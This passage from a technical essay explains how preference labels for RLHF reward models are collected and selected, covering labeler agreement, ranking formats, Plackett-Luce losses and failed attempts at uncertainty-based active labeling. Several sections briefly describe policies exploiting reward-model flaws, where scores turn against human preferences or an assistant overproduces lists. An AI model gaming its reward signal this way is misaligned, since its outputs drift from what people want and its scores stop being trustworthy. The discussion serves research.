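This took far more time than comparing clips of Atari games. The training set of about 65,000 comparisons required thousands of hours of labeling. Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison and cost $14,500 at the US minimum wage, compared with the $36 that Christiano and colleagues had estimated for 5,000 labels. Training also required more computation, with reinforcement learning for the larger policy taking about 320 GPU-days.

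Agreement with the researchers rose sharply. The 2019 labelers chose among four responses and the 2020 labelers between two, so the raw percentages are not comparable. A rough correction is to subtract the agreement that random choices would produce and divide by the most that anyone could gain over it:

corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

| Reddit summaries | Labeler and researcher | Two researchers | Corrected: labeler and researcher | Corrected: two researchers |
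|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 38% | 61% | 17% | 48% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 77% | 73% | 54% | 46% |

The researchers agreed with one another about as well in both years, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. The labelers had risen from far below that level to roughly match it. Part of the gain comes from the team leaving out comparisons in which either person had no preference. The 77% also covers only summaries from one early model. Across the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73%, or 46% after the correction.

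The researchers switched to batches and improved their management of labelers at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. They could also have introduced hourly pay, a chat room and better instructions while collecting comparisons continuously. Batches mainly gave them time to use what they learned about the labelers before the next round of training.

Some of the apparent failure of 2019 also came from the data. The 2020 labelers again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed with them after checking. In a sample of 143 judgments, the article's opening won by a wide margin in 20. Of the human summaries that lost in these cases, 13 left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and 10 included information that wasn't in the article.

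The Reddit results are a better test of whether labeling had improved. In 2019, labelers preferred a post's first three sentences to the human summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 such copied summaries did poorly. The team had filtered the posts and summaries in between, but a reversal that large probably also reflects a change in how people judged the summaries.

### One label per comparison

Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a pool shared with other labelers, so the researchers could compare labelers and show them where they disagreed. On part of the training data with enough shared answers, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected only one label per comparison, "in order to maximize label throughput".

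The entropy measure introduced with BALD shows why this was a reasonable choice. Suppose the reward model should learn the researchers' preferences, and the researchers are equally likely to prefer either summary. A label that matches their preference 72% of the time then provides 0.14 bits, which is 1 bit minus the entropy of a 72% prediction. The majority vote of three labels on the same comparison provides 0.22 bits. Three labels on three different comparisons provide 0.43 bits, about twice as much for the same money.

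The calculation assumes that labelers make independent mistakes. If they share a habit, as in 2019, neither approach will remove it. The calculation also uses an average, although some comparisons were much harder than others. Researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest kind, which compared a supervised model's summary with the human one. They agreed only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy after reinforcement learning. A selection rule that favored close comparisons would send labelers more of these hard cases, and paying for a second opinion might then be worthwhile.

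Cleaning the data afterwards generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful, but dropping them still reduced accuracy. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with the rest did not help either. The team had already dismissed its weakest labelers, so the remaining labels may have been good enough to keep. The test labels also came from the same workforce, so the test could not reveal a bias that all the workers shared.

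These results provide little evidence about adaptive selection. Deleting a label after paying for it saves nothing, so even a slightly useful label is worth keeping. A selection rule decides which labels to buy, and at that stage a slightly useful label takes the place of a better one.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. A selection rule that made each label worth two random ones would therefore have raised accuracy by about 1.1 points for the same budget. Average accuracy can understate the value of a label that exposes a flaw in the reward model, since a policy may exploit the flaw even if it appears in few of the test comparisons.

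### People chose the policies, not the pairs

Ziegler and colleagues had suggested scoring individual pairs for their value in training, but a year later Stiennon and colleagues describe no attempt to do so. They did choose which models would write the summaries, but without a systematic plan, doing what seemed best at the time "in the spirit of exploratory research". They thought a simpler, more orderly approach could probably have reproduced their results.

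The paper's appendix counts the labels behind each of four successive reward models, and adding them up shows how the mix changed.

| Reward model | Labels in total | Labels added | Share of added labels with a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0% |
| Second | 41,914 | 31,124 | 0% |
| Third | 47,145 | 5,231 | 50% |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 17,564 | 69% |

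Over the whole project, only 23% of comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. More than half compared a summary from one of two early supervised models with a human summary or with another summary from the same model. In the continuous system of 2019, most labels gathered during training were for outputs of the policy as it stood at the time. Labelers still preferred the 2020 policies' summaries to the human ones, choosing the smaller policy's 61% of the time. A team could evidently train a good policy even when most of its labels were for other models' responses, at least when it started from a competent supervised model.

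Sampling from several models also let the team check its labelers by repeating an old comparison. Most batches included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. If labelers' standards had changed, their preference between the two would probably have changed as well, but it stayed roughly constant from batch to batch. Unlike the hidden tests of 2019, this check did not depend on the current policy still writing like the original one.

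A reward model did influence some of what labelers saw. In a method called best-of-N, a supervised model writes N summaries and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. About 18% of the comparisons included a summary chosen this way, from 8 to 512 candidates. The score measured predicted quality, not uncertainty, so this was not adaptive selection. But the highest-scoring summary of 512 is quite likely to be one that the reward model has overrated, and labeling it can correct the mistake.

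The team also examined policies that might have exploited the reward model, training several against the third reward model with penalties of different strengths. As the penalty weakened and the policy moved further from its starting point, summaries improved at first. Then they got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Nearly half of the labels added for the fourth reward model were for summaries from two policies trained with the weaker penalties, and each of these labels compared two summaries from the same policy. The researchers chose which policies to sample, and this led them to a region where the reward model needed more data, but they did not select individual pairs.

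## Ranking several responses to each prompt

A team can get more information from its labelers without choosing better pairs. A labeler has to read a news article before comparing two summaries of it, and a single comparison yields little information for that effort. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had people choose the best of four responses, which spread the work of reading and understanding the prompt over more options. They had also tried asking for scores in early experiments, but people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained numbers.

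Choosing the best of four responses settles only three of the six possible pairs, because it leaves the other three responses unordered. Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's labelers rank all the responses they saw for a prompt, between four and nine at a time, "to speed up comparison collection". This format is known as K-wise ranking, where K is the number of responses.

Ranking K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, which would give about 199,000 pairs if labelers always ranked four responses and about 1.2 million if they always ranked nine. Ouyang and colleagues don't say how often labelers ranked each number of responses, and they dropped pairs that labelers marked as tied. Even 199,000 pairs is about three times the size of the 2020 summarization dataset.

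Labelers did most of their work before ranking the responses. They scored each one on its own from 1 to 7 for quality and answered up to eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. In a ranking of nine, each response is compared with the other eight, so the time spent assessing it contributes to eight pairs.

### What a labeler's time buys

The number of pairs overstates how much information the labeler has provided. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third pair adds nothing. Four responses form six pairs, which would have 64 possible outcomes if they were independent, but four responses can be ordered in only 24 ways. A ranking of K responses therefore carries at most log₂(K!) bits, which is 4.6 bits for four responses and 18.5 for nine. It reaches that maximum only if every order was equally likely beforehand and the labeler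 makes no mistakes.

The table compares formats using invented but plausible timings of 60 seconds to read a prompt and 30 seconds to read each response. It leaves out label noise and the time to sort the responses.

| Task | Reading time | Pairs | Most information | Time per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of 2 | 120 seconds | 1 | 1 bit | 120 seconds |
| Choose the best of 4 | 180 seconds | 3 | 2 bits | 90 seconds |
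| Rank 4 | 180 seconds | 6 | 4.6 bits | 39 seconds |
| Rank 6 | 240 seconds | 15 | 9.5 bits | 25 seconds |
| Rank 9 | 330 seconds | 36 | 18.5 bits | 18 seconds |

Ranking six responses takes 16 seconds per pair, while comparing pairs separately takes 120, so ranking produces 7.5 times as many comparisons in the same time. It produces 4.7 times as much information, measured in bits.

Much of this saving would remain if the prompt took no time to read. A separate comparison would then take 60 seconds, and a ranking of six would take 180, or 19 seconds per bit. The ranking would still be three times as efficient because the labeler reads each response once and uses it in five pairs. This matters for InstructGPT because half of the prompts in its reward-model training set were no longer than 64 tokens, or roughly fifty words. Ziegler and colleagues' argument about the time spent reading the prompt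 fits summarization better, where the prompt includes a whole article or post.

An experiment with two simulated tasks, driving a car and landing a spacecraft, supports asking for a ranking rather than only the best option. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), the learning algorithm did as well with rankings of three options as with choices of the best of five. The two kinds of answer can also carry similar amounts of information, at most 2.6 bits for the ranking and 2.3 for the choice.

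### Why shuffled pairs caused overfitting

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, as if they were ordinary comparisons, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit. The model learned details of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones.

The pairs from one prompt are strongly correlated. They share a prompt and a labeler, and in a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, with the best response winning all eight of its pairs. Shuffling spreads these pairs across different training updates, so one pass over the dataset trains the model on the same response up to eight times. This repetition was risky because the reward model overfitted quickly when the team deliberately made several passes over the data.

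The team solved the problem by putting all of a prompt's pairs into the same update, as a single item in the batch. For a prompt with K responses, the loss is

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. It is the pairwise loss from before, averaged over the prompt's pairs. Each response now affects only one update per pass. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reward model no longer overfitted and predicted new comparisons much better, though they give no figures for the improvement.

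The change also saved computation. When the model processes all the pairs together, it scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores. Processing the 36 pairs one at a time would mean scoring responses 72 times. Each update covered 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons, so the training run took only about 520 updates.

Because the loss is an average, a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four, although it contains much more information. This keeps a few long rankings from dominating the training, but the reward model learns less from them than it could.

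### A formula for the whole ranking

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats them as separate judgments. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists, describes a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and continues to the end of the list. If r(1) is the score of the top response and r(K) the score of the bottom one, then

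P(ranking) = ∏ e^(r(k)) / (e^(r(k)) + e^(r(k+1)) + … + e^(r(K))),

where the product runs from k = 1 to K − 1. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The first factor alone is the probability that Ziegler and colleagues used for their best-of-four labels.

Suppose four responses are equally good. Plackett-Luce gives each of the 24 possible orders a probability of 1/24. Multiplying the probabilities of the six pairs gives each order only 1/64, because it also assigns probability to 40 circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can produce. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes splitting a ranking into pairs as keeping the data but discarding the ranking's joint structure.

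*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two methods, assuming that people rank according to Plackett-Luce and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, both methods approach the true reward as the data grow, but the full formula eventually gives a more precise estimate from the same rankings. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, the full formula had the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine.

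The loss from splitting is simple to calculate when the responses are equally good. Fisher information converts a ranking into the number of independent comparisons of the same responses that would estimate their scores just as precisely. That number is 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) with the full formula and 3K(K − 1) / (2(K + 1)) after splitting.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with the full formula | Worth after splitting |
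|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 comparisons | 3.6 comparisons |
| 6 | 15 | 7.1 comparisons | 6.4 comparisons |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 comparisons | 10.8 comparisons |

Splitting rankings into pairs wastes about 6% of the information in a ranking of four responses and about 12% in a ranking of nine, so InstructGPT probably gave up little by using the simpler loss. Splitting also makes it easy to handle ties, which Ouyang and colleagues encouraged when responses seemed similar. A team can drop a tied pair and keep the rest, while the standard Plackett-Luce formula requires a complete order.

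The table measures the value of a ranking better than the limits in bits do, because it accounts for the noise that the formula assumes in people's choices. With the same reading times as before, ranking six responses takes as long as two separate comparisons and is worth about six comparisons. To save as much time, a rule for selecting pairs would have to make each label worth about three labels on random pairs.

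Proof that longer rankings help came later. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for the full formula gets worse as K grows, which they attributed to a loose analysis. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) pointed out that earlier guarantees generally did not improve with longer rankings, and proved one that does.

### When longer rankings stop paying

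The calculations so far have ignored the time it takes to sort the responses. Even with the best procedure, putting six responses in order can take ten head-to-head judgments, and nine can take 19. At 5 seconds per judgment, ranking six responses could take 290 seconds instead of 240, which is still well worth the time.

Long responses are a bigger problem, because a labeler may not remember them well enough to compare them without rereading. If the labeler reread both responses for every judgment, at 30 seconds per response, the ranking would take 840 seconds. That is about 131 seconds for each comparison's worth of information, slightly longer than a separate comparison takes. InstructGPT's responses could run to 1,000 tokens, so some rankings may have taken nearly this long.

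People also find long lists hard to judge. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes rankings as more informative than pairs but more burdensome for the labeler. Zhu and colleagues cite Saaty and Ozdemir's (2003) advice to ask people about no more than seven options. InstructGPT's longest rankings exceeded that limit.

InstructGPT's labelers seem to have coped fairly well, though there is little evidence. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, about as often as researchers had agreed when comparing pairs of summaries in 2020. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, six found the work repetitive and seven disagreed. But the agreement figure does not separate short rankings from long ones, and labelers who disliked the job may have been less likely to answer the survey.

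Rankings also reduce the variety of prompts that a team can cover. At the reading times above, labelers could compare pairs of responses on 30,000 prompts in a thousand hours, or rank six responses on 15,000. Covering more prompts is useful because the reward model must later score answers to prompts that no labeler has seen, and the number of comparisons doesn't measure this benefit.

If a reward model adds up weighted features, nine responses to one prompt form 36 pairs but can differ in at most eight independent directions. Thirty-six comparisons on different prompts could provide information about 36 directions. Zhu and colleagues' simulations could not show this disadvantage because they used only three features, and a single ranking of four responses can cover all three. Ouyang and colleagues did not report a test comparing rankings with separate pairs for the same labeling time, so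 the best balance between them for a language model is unclear.

Ranking is less practical in conversations. Lambert explains that when labelers judge every reply in a chat, the conversation normally continues from the reply they chose. The labeler only needs to pick one reply to continue, and ranking the rejected replies at every turn would slow the chat down. Ranking also saves less reading time, because a labeler who has followed the conversation already knows most of the context for the next comparison.

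### Does ranking make selection unnecessary?

A labeler who ranks six responses labels all fifteen pairs among them, including whichever pair an algorithm would have chosen as the most informative, so nobody needs an uncertainty estimate to find that pair. Ranking can also be combined with adaptive selection, since an algorithm could still choose which prompts to label or which six responses to show from a larger pool. Ouyang and colleagues mentioned only speed as a benefit when they explained the format, and they never presented ranking as a substitute for selection.

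Adikari and colleagues ran a related test with a simulated running robot. They varied how much behavior each query showed, using clips of 1, 35 or 50 timesteps, with 300 queries for each simulated teacher. Policies trained on the shorter clips improved faster at first but leveled off after about 200,000 steps of training. Policies trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving.

Using longer clips helped more than choosing pairs by the entropy-based rule, which gave only a modest gain. Adikari and colleagues concluded that the amount of behavior in each query matters significantly more than which segments an algorithm chooses.

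The experiment offers only indirect support for ranking, because a longer clip is more like a longer response than an extra response to the same prompt. The teachers were programs that could judge a long clip as easily as a short one, and the team held the number of queries fixed instead of the time a person would need to answer them. The shortest clips lasted a single timestep and showed almost no behavior, so they make a weak baseline. Adikari and colleagues note that the method still worked with shorter clips.

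### Most teams still compare two responses

Pairs remain the usual format even though rankings are efficient. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2026) say that work on aligning language models mostly relies on choosing the better of two responses. According to Lambert, the most common way to collect preferences is a scale on which labelers mark which response they prefer and how strongly. It is unknown whether the developers of the leading models still use longer rankings.

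Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale of this kind. A labeler talked with the model and chose between two possible replies, which suits a live conversation much better than sorting nine would. An answer on an eight-point scale can carry up to 3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a plain choice, but Anthropic reduced it to a winner and a loser before training the reward model. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes other methods that use the extra detail by requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences, and cites the 2023 paper on Meta's Llama 2 as an example.

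Teams that have longer lists of responses sometimes reduce them to pairs. Lambert describes a method used with UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, in which developers pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, discarding the order of the remaining responses. Teams don't need to do this for training, since Tang and Feng's framework trains a policy directly on rankings and includes DPO on pairs as a special case.

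The return to pairs also restores some of the argument for adaptive selection. A team that samples sixteen responses to a prompt and shows a labeler only two gets a label for one of 120 possible pairs. Choosing that pair well could be worthwhile if the reward model's uncertainty estimates were good enough to show which pair to label.

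## Why reward models could not say which labels they needed

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) of DeepMind tested whether reward models built from a language model could pick comparisons that were more useful than random ones. They knew of no earlier attempt. They wanted to reduce labeling time, since 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work. They found no evidence that the chosen comparisons were better than random ones.

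### Four ways to spend 4,096 labels

Nobody had to label anything new for the test. Gleave and Irving reused the comparisons of summaries that OpenAI had collected by 2020, hiding each label until the algorithm asked for it. Their main experiment used a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, a small relative of DeepMind's Gopher. They built an ensemble from it as follows:

1. Copy the pretrained network once for each member.
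2. Replace each copy's final layer with a new one that has its own random starting weights.
3. For each member separately, count every comparison either twice or not at all, with equal probability, so that the members learn from different data.
4. Train all the layers of every member on the comparisons.

For each of the 4,096 labels, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of 92,858 and asked for the label on one of them. The experiment compared four ways to choose it:

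- **Random choice** served as the baseline.
- **Uncertainty sampling** took the pair with a predicted preference closest to 50%.
- **Thompson sampling** picked one member of the ensemble at random and took the item to which that member gave the highest reward.
- **Maximum variance** took the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities differed most, much as the 2017 system had done.

Thompson sampling favors summaries that score well, but labeling those summaries may not improve the reward model most. Maximum variance is a more direct test of adaptive selection.

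Gleave and Irving trained with five random seeds. No method significantly beat random choice, either on Reddit posts or on news articles, which the models had not seen in training. The result was the same with only 1,024 labels.

Five runs were too few to rule out a useful gain. The same 417-million-parameter model, trained on the full dataset, averaged 61.8% accuracy over five runs, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3 points. Stiennon and colleagues had found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1 points, so the experiment could easily have missed the benefit of a rule that made each label worth two random ones.

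Gleave and Irving pointed out that the fixed pool may also have limited selection, because their algorithm could choose only among pairs that OpenAI had already sent to labelers. With live labelers, it could have generated new summaries and looked for pairs on which the ensemble's predictions differed more. The task was also narrow, and random sampling may cover summaries of Reddit posts quite well but do worse on open-ended conversation. If all the pairs in the pool were about equally informative, no selection rule could have beaten random sampling. Gleave and Irving suggested estimating the best possible result by repeatedly adding whichever comparison most improved accuracy on held-out data, but left that to later work.

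The result came too late to explain the decisions of 2019 and 2020. It appeared in the same month as the InstructGPT paper, so it can't explain how OpenAI collected that paper's labels either. It may help explain why teams kept using random batches, because it gave any team considering selection a published reason not to try it. Researchers kept studying the question, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) still tested whether selection gave consistent gains in online DPO.

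### Good averages can hide bad predictions

Gleave and Irving sorted the ensemble's predictions into ten groups by confidence and found that the predictions were fairly well calibrated overall. If a model is calibrated, then among all pairs for which it gives the favored response a 70% chance, labelers choose that response about 70% of the time. Calibration improved with larger models and more data.

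However, calibration describes averages, so a calibrated model can still be wrong about many individual pairs. Suppose a reward model predicts a 70% chance that response A wins in each of 200 pairs, 100 of them wedding toasts from earlier and 100 of them mathematical proofs.

| | Toasts | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that A wins | 70% on every pair | 70% on every pair |
| What labelers choose | On each pair, 70% of labelers choose A | All choose A on 70 pairs, and all choose B on the other 30 |
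| Labels in favor of A | 70% | 70% |
| Average error in the prediction | 0 | 0.88 bits |

The model is perfectly calibrated on both groups, but further training could improve every prediction about the proofs and none about the toasts. Ensemble disagreement is supposed to separate the two groups, but if every member predicts 70% for every pair, there is no disagreement and BALD's formula gives all the pairs the same score.

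To test how well ensemble disagreement identified real errors, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability for each pair, which can't be determined from one or two human labels. They instead trained a reward model on the full human dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the artificial labels from this "oracle" and compared the ensemble's error on each pair with the variance among its members.

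They measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 if the most contested pairs always have the largest errors and 0 if there is no relationship. The correlation was 0.25 with three members and rose to only 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error.

A correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error still gives some information about which pairs the model predicts badly. If both followed bell curves, the pair with the most disagreement out of 16 random pairs would have an error about 0.64 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.77 if the correlation were perfect. So poor uncertainty estimates may not be the only reason for the null result. Labeling a badly predicted pair may correct the prediction for that pair and few others. Gleave and Irving doubted that the selection rule was at fault, because a similar rule had worked in 2017,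 but this is weak evidence, since random pairs had beaten the 2017 rule on some tasks.

They extrapolated from the rise between 3 and 42 members and suggested that an ensemble of thousands might be good enough. This seems optimistic. If predictions are normally distributed, the variance among three members has a typical error of about 100% as an estimate, and with 42 members the error falls to about 22%. Those 42 members already provide most of the benefit of measuring disagreement more precisely, and extra members from the same source would repeat any mistake that the first 42 shared.

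#### How coin flips use up the budget

Uncertainty sampling also tends to pick toss-ups, which can waste most of the labels. Suppose a tenth of the pool consists of true toss-ups, and the model correctly predicts 50% for them and something else for every other pair. The rule then picks a toss-up whenever its 16 random candidates include at least one, which happens 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). About 3,300 of its 4,096 labels would go to toss-ups, compared with about 410 under random choice.

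Gleave and Irving conjectured that something like this had happened. OpenAI's researchers had seen in 2020 that the noise in judgments of summaries varies a lot from pair to pair. But the conjecture can't explain why maximum variance also failed, since that rule skips a pair whenever all the models in the ensemble give both summaries about even odds.

### Were the ensemble members too alike?

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble failed because its members all came from one pretrained network and were too similar. They did not test an ensemble with several pretrained networks. The idea is plausible because fine-tuning on a few thousand labels changes a network only slightly. If the pretrained network has no internal feature that separates a valid proof from a flawed one, its fine-tuned copies will probably all misjudge the same proofs.

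Work on other kinds of networks supports part of this account. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, report that models fine-tuned from one network stay in the same "basin", a region of similar parameter settings, which limits their diversity. Training them hard enough to leave the basin loses the benefits of pretraining and makes the ensemble worse. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) had already reported better results from ensembles of separately pretrained networks than from ensembles of one network fine-tuned in different ways.

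In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google ran a direct test on reward models. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each of the five networks five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task.

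The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when one model picked the best of many responses and the others scored its pick. Models built from the same pretrained network as the first scored the pick higher than models from other networks did, so they evidently shared some of the first model's mistakes. When two models from different networks each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

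The team then used ensembles of five reward models to pick summaries, with a larger reward model as the judge. Summaries picked by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble built from one pretrained network raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble built from five pretrained networks raised it to 90%. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore gave less than half the gain of using five pretrained networks.

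These results support the suspicion that shared pretraining limits an ensemble, although Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles only to score responses, never to choose comparisons for labeling. Separate pretraining did not solve the problem either. When the team trained an assistant against the ensemble of five networks, about half of the assistant's answers ended up containing lists, compared with only about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons, preferred and rejected alike. The networks all scored lists highly, so a rule that selects for disagreement would not have sent those answers to people.

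A reward model's pretrained network can still influence it after a great deal of labeling. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on identical comparisons. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love", while those based on Llama tended to favor words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took around 100,000 comparisons, and reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after that. Gleave and Irving had only 4,096 labels to move their models away from a common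 starting point.

#### Agreement on a mistake

Some simple algebra shows why shared errors are so damaging to selection. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error on a response into a part that all members share and a part of its own. With J members,

variance of the ensemble's error = V(shared) + V(own) / J

expected disagreement = V(own) × (J − 1) / J.

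The second formula leaves out the shared part. The table applies both formulas to two invented ensembles of five, in which every member is equally accurate.

| V(shared) | V(own) | Variance of the ensemble's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The second ensemble has more than twice the error variance but shows a quarter of the disagreement. Afrin and Shihab proved that no calculation on the members' scores alone can identify the error that the members share; that takes outside evidence, such as a human label. Random sampling gathers some of that evidence because it gives human labelers pairs on which the whole ensemble agrees, including those on which it is wrong, whereas maximum-variance selection avoids such pairs.

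In tests with real AI judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. The true figure could be higher, because they measured errors against another AI judge, and their analysis shows that noise in that judge looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

#### One pretrained network is sometimes enough

Irving also co-wrote the best evidence against the similarity explanation, *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022). The team fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters, on standard classification tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Ensembles and dropout, both built on a single pretrained BERT, selected better examples than random sampling. A new method called an epinet needed about half as many labels as random sampling.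 With rules based on a single model's uncertainty, performance leveled off early, apparently because the rules favored noisy examples.

Most of those tasks have an answer that careful readers agree on, while people often disagree about which summary is better. The team also tuned each method's settings on one of the tasks, which requires labels that a new project would not have. Even so, useful selection was possible with a shared pretrained network, so sharing the network is unlikely to fully explain the earlier failure.

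In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), Melo, Tigas and colleagues blamed both poor uncertainty estimates and redundancy (near-copies within a batch), the problem *BatchBALD* addresses. Their method favors prompts unlike those already chosen, and it beat random sampling on the same Reddit comparisons. Redundancy probably explains less of Gleave and Irving's result, because they chose each pair from only 16 random candidates, which kept the selection varied.

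### The cost of an ensemble and its cheaper substitutes

A full ensemble multiplies most of the memory and compute that a reward model needs. Training with Adam, a common optimizer, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter reward model needs roughly 112 GB, and five trained at the same time need 560 GB. Training them one after another saves memory but takes five times as long. Choosing each of 4,096 pairs to label from 16 candidates also means scoring 131,072 responses, which takes 655,360 scores with five members, while random choice needs none.

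An ensemble of separately pretrained networks would cost far more. As *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) explains, pretraining is so expensive that developers usually release only one version of a large model, so most teams have no second network to start from.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get several predictions from one network.

| Method | What varies between predictions | What all predictions share |
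|---|---|---|
| Several heads | Small networks that turn the language model's features into a score | The language model, usually frozen |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | Small sets of weights added throughout the network | The original weights |
| Dropout | Which random parts of the network are switched off | All the weights |
| Bayesian last layer | The plausible weights of one linear final layer | The language model |
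| Epinet | Random numbers fed into a small extra network | The language model |

Freezing the language model saves the most computation. Melo and colleagues computed its features once, stored them, and trained only small networks of a few million parameters each, so they could use language models of up to 140 billion parameters on a single graphics processor.

The Bayesian last layer doesn't need an ensemble at all. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of the features z and calculates the uncertainty of a score as

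u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where H is a matrix that grows as people label pairs that differ in those features. With a single feature, and labeled pairs that differ by 1 in it, the uncertainty is 1/√(n + 1) after n labels if the starting value of H is 1. It falls from 1 with no labels to 0.32 after 9 and 0.1 after 99. In this form, which researchers often use because it is cheap to update, the result depends on which pairs people labeled and not on what they answered. The uncertainty shrinks even if the answers keep contradicting the model.

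An epinet is a small network that takes the language model's features and random numbers as input. Part of it has fixed random weights, which make its predictions vary at first. Training removes this variation where labels are plentiful, and the remaining variation serves as the measure of uncertainty. The language model runs once per response, and only the epinet runs repeatedly. Osband and colleagues use "epistemic neural network" for all models that produce varied predictions in this way, including ordinary ensembles. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applies the term to several heads on a frozen language model.

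These substitutes need less computation because they share even more than Gleave and Irving's ensemble, whose members had at least fine-tuned every layer separately. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of robot control, found that fully separate networks were about half as overconfident as heads on one shared network. Even so, the separate networks' ranges that should have contained the true value 68% of the time contained it only 15% of the time.

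In theory, too, disagreement need not mean missing knowledge. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), the disagreement in an ensemble trained on one fixed dataset can simply reflect the size of the random starting weights. In the paper's simplified model, doubling that size quadruples the variance with no change in the data. But the variance quadruples for every input, so the most contested pair remains the most contested. The scaling is a bigger problem for a method such as Melo and colleagues', which adds disagreement to a separate score for variety and has to balance the two.

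The most systematic comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models is *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich. It tested heads, adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer on language models with 600 million to 32 billion parameters, but adapters and dropout required so much computation that they were tested only on models with 4 billion or fewer. Its main score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalized confident mistakes. No method consistently scored best. Gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence in the larger ones. They measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates but did not use them to choose which labels to collect.

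The choice of starting network mattered more than the method. Heads and the Bayesian last layer did much better on top of a public reward model than on an ordinary language model, and *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies could have benefited from starting with one. The public reward models had been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. For a new kind of task that no such model covers well, a team may need to collect many labels before its uncertainty estimates are good enough to help choose the next ones.

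## Weekly rounds, vendor contracts and the cost of retraining

Uncertainty estimates go out of date as new labels arrive, so a team that selects comparisons adaptively has to keep retraining its reward model. Reports from Anthropic and Meta since 2022 describe a slower routine, in which labelers complete a large round of comparisons before engineers train new models on the results. Retraining after every few labels would disrupt this routine and be very expensive. Choosing better comparisons for rounds already planned would cost much less.

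### Five weeks of fresh models at Anthropic

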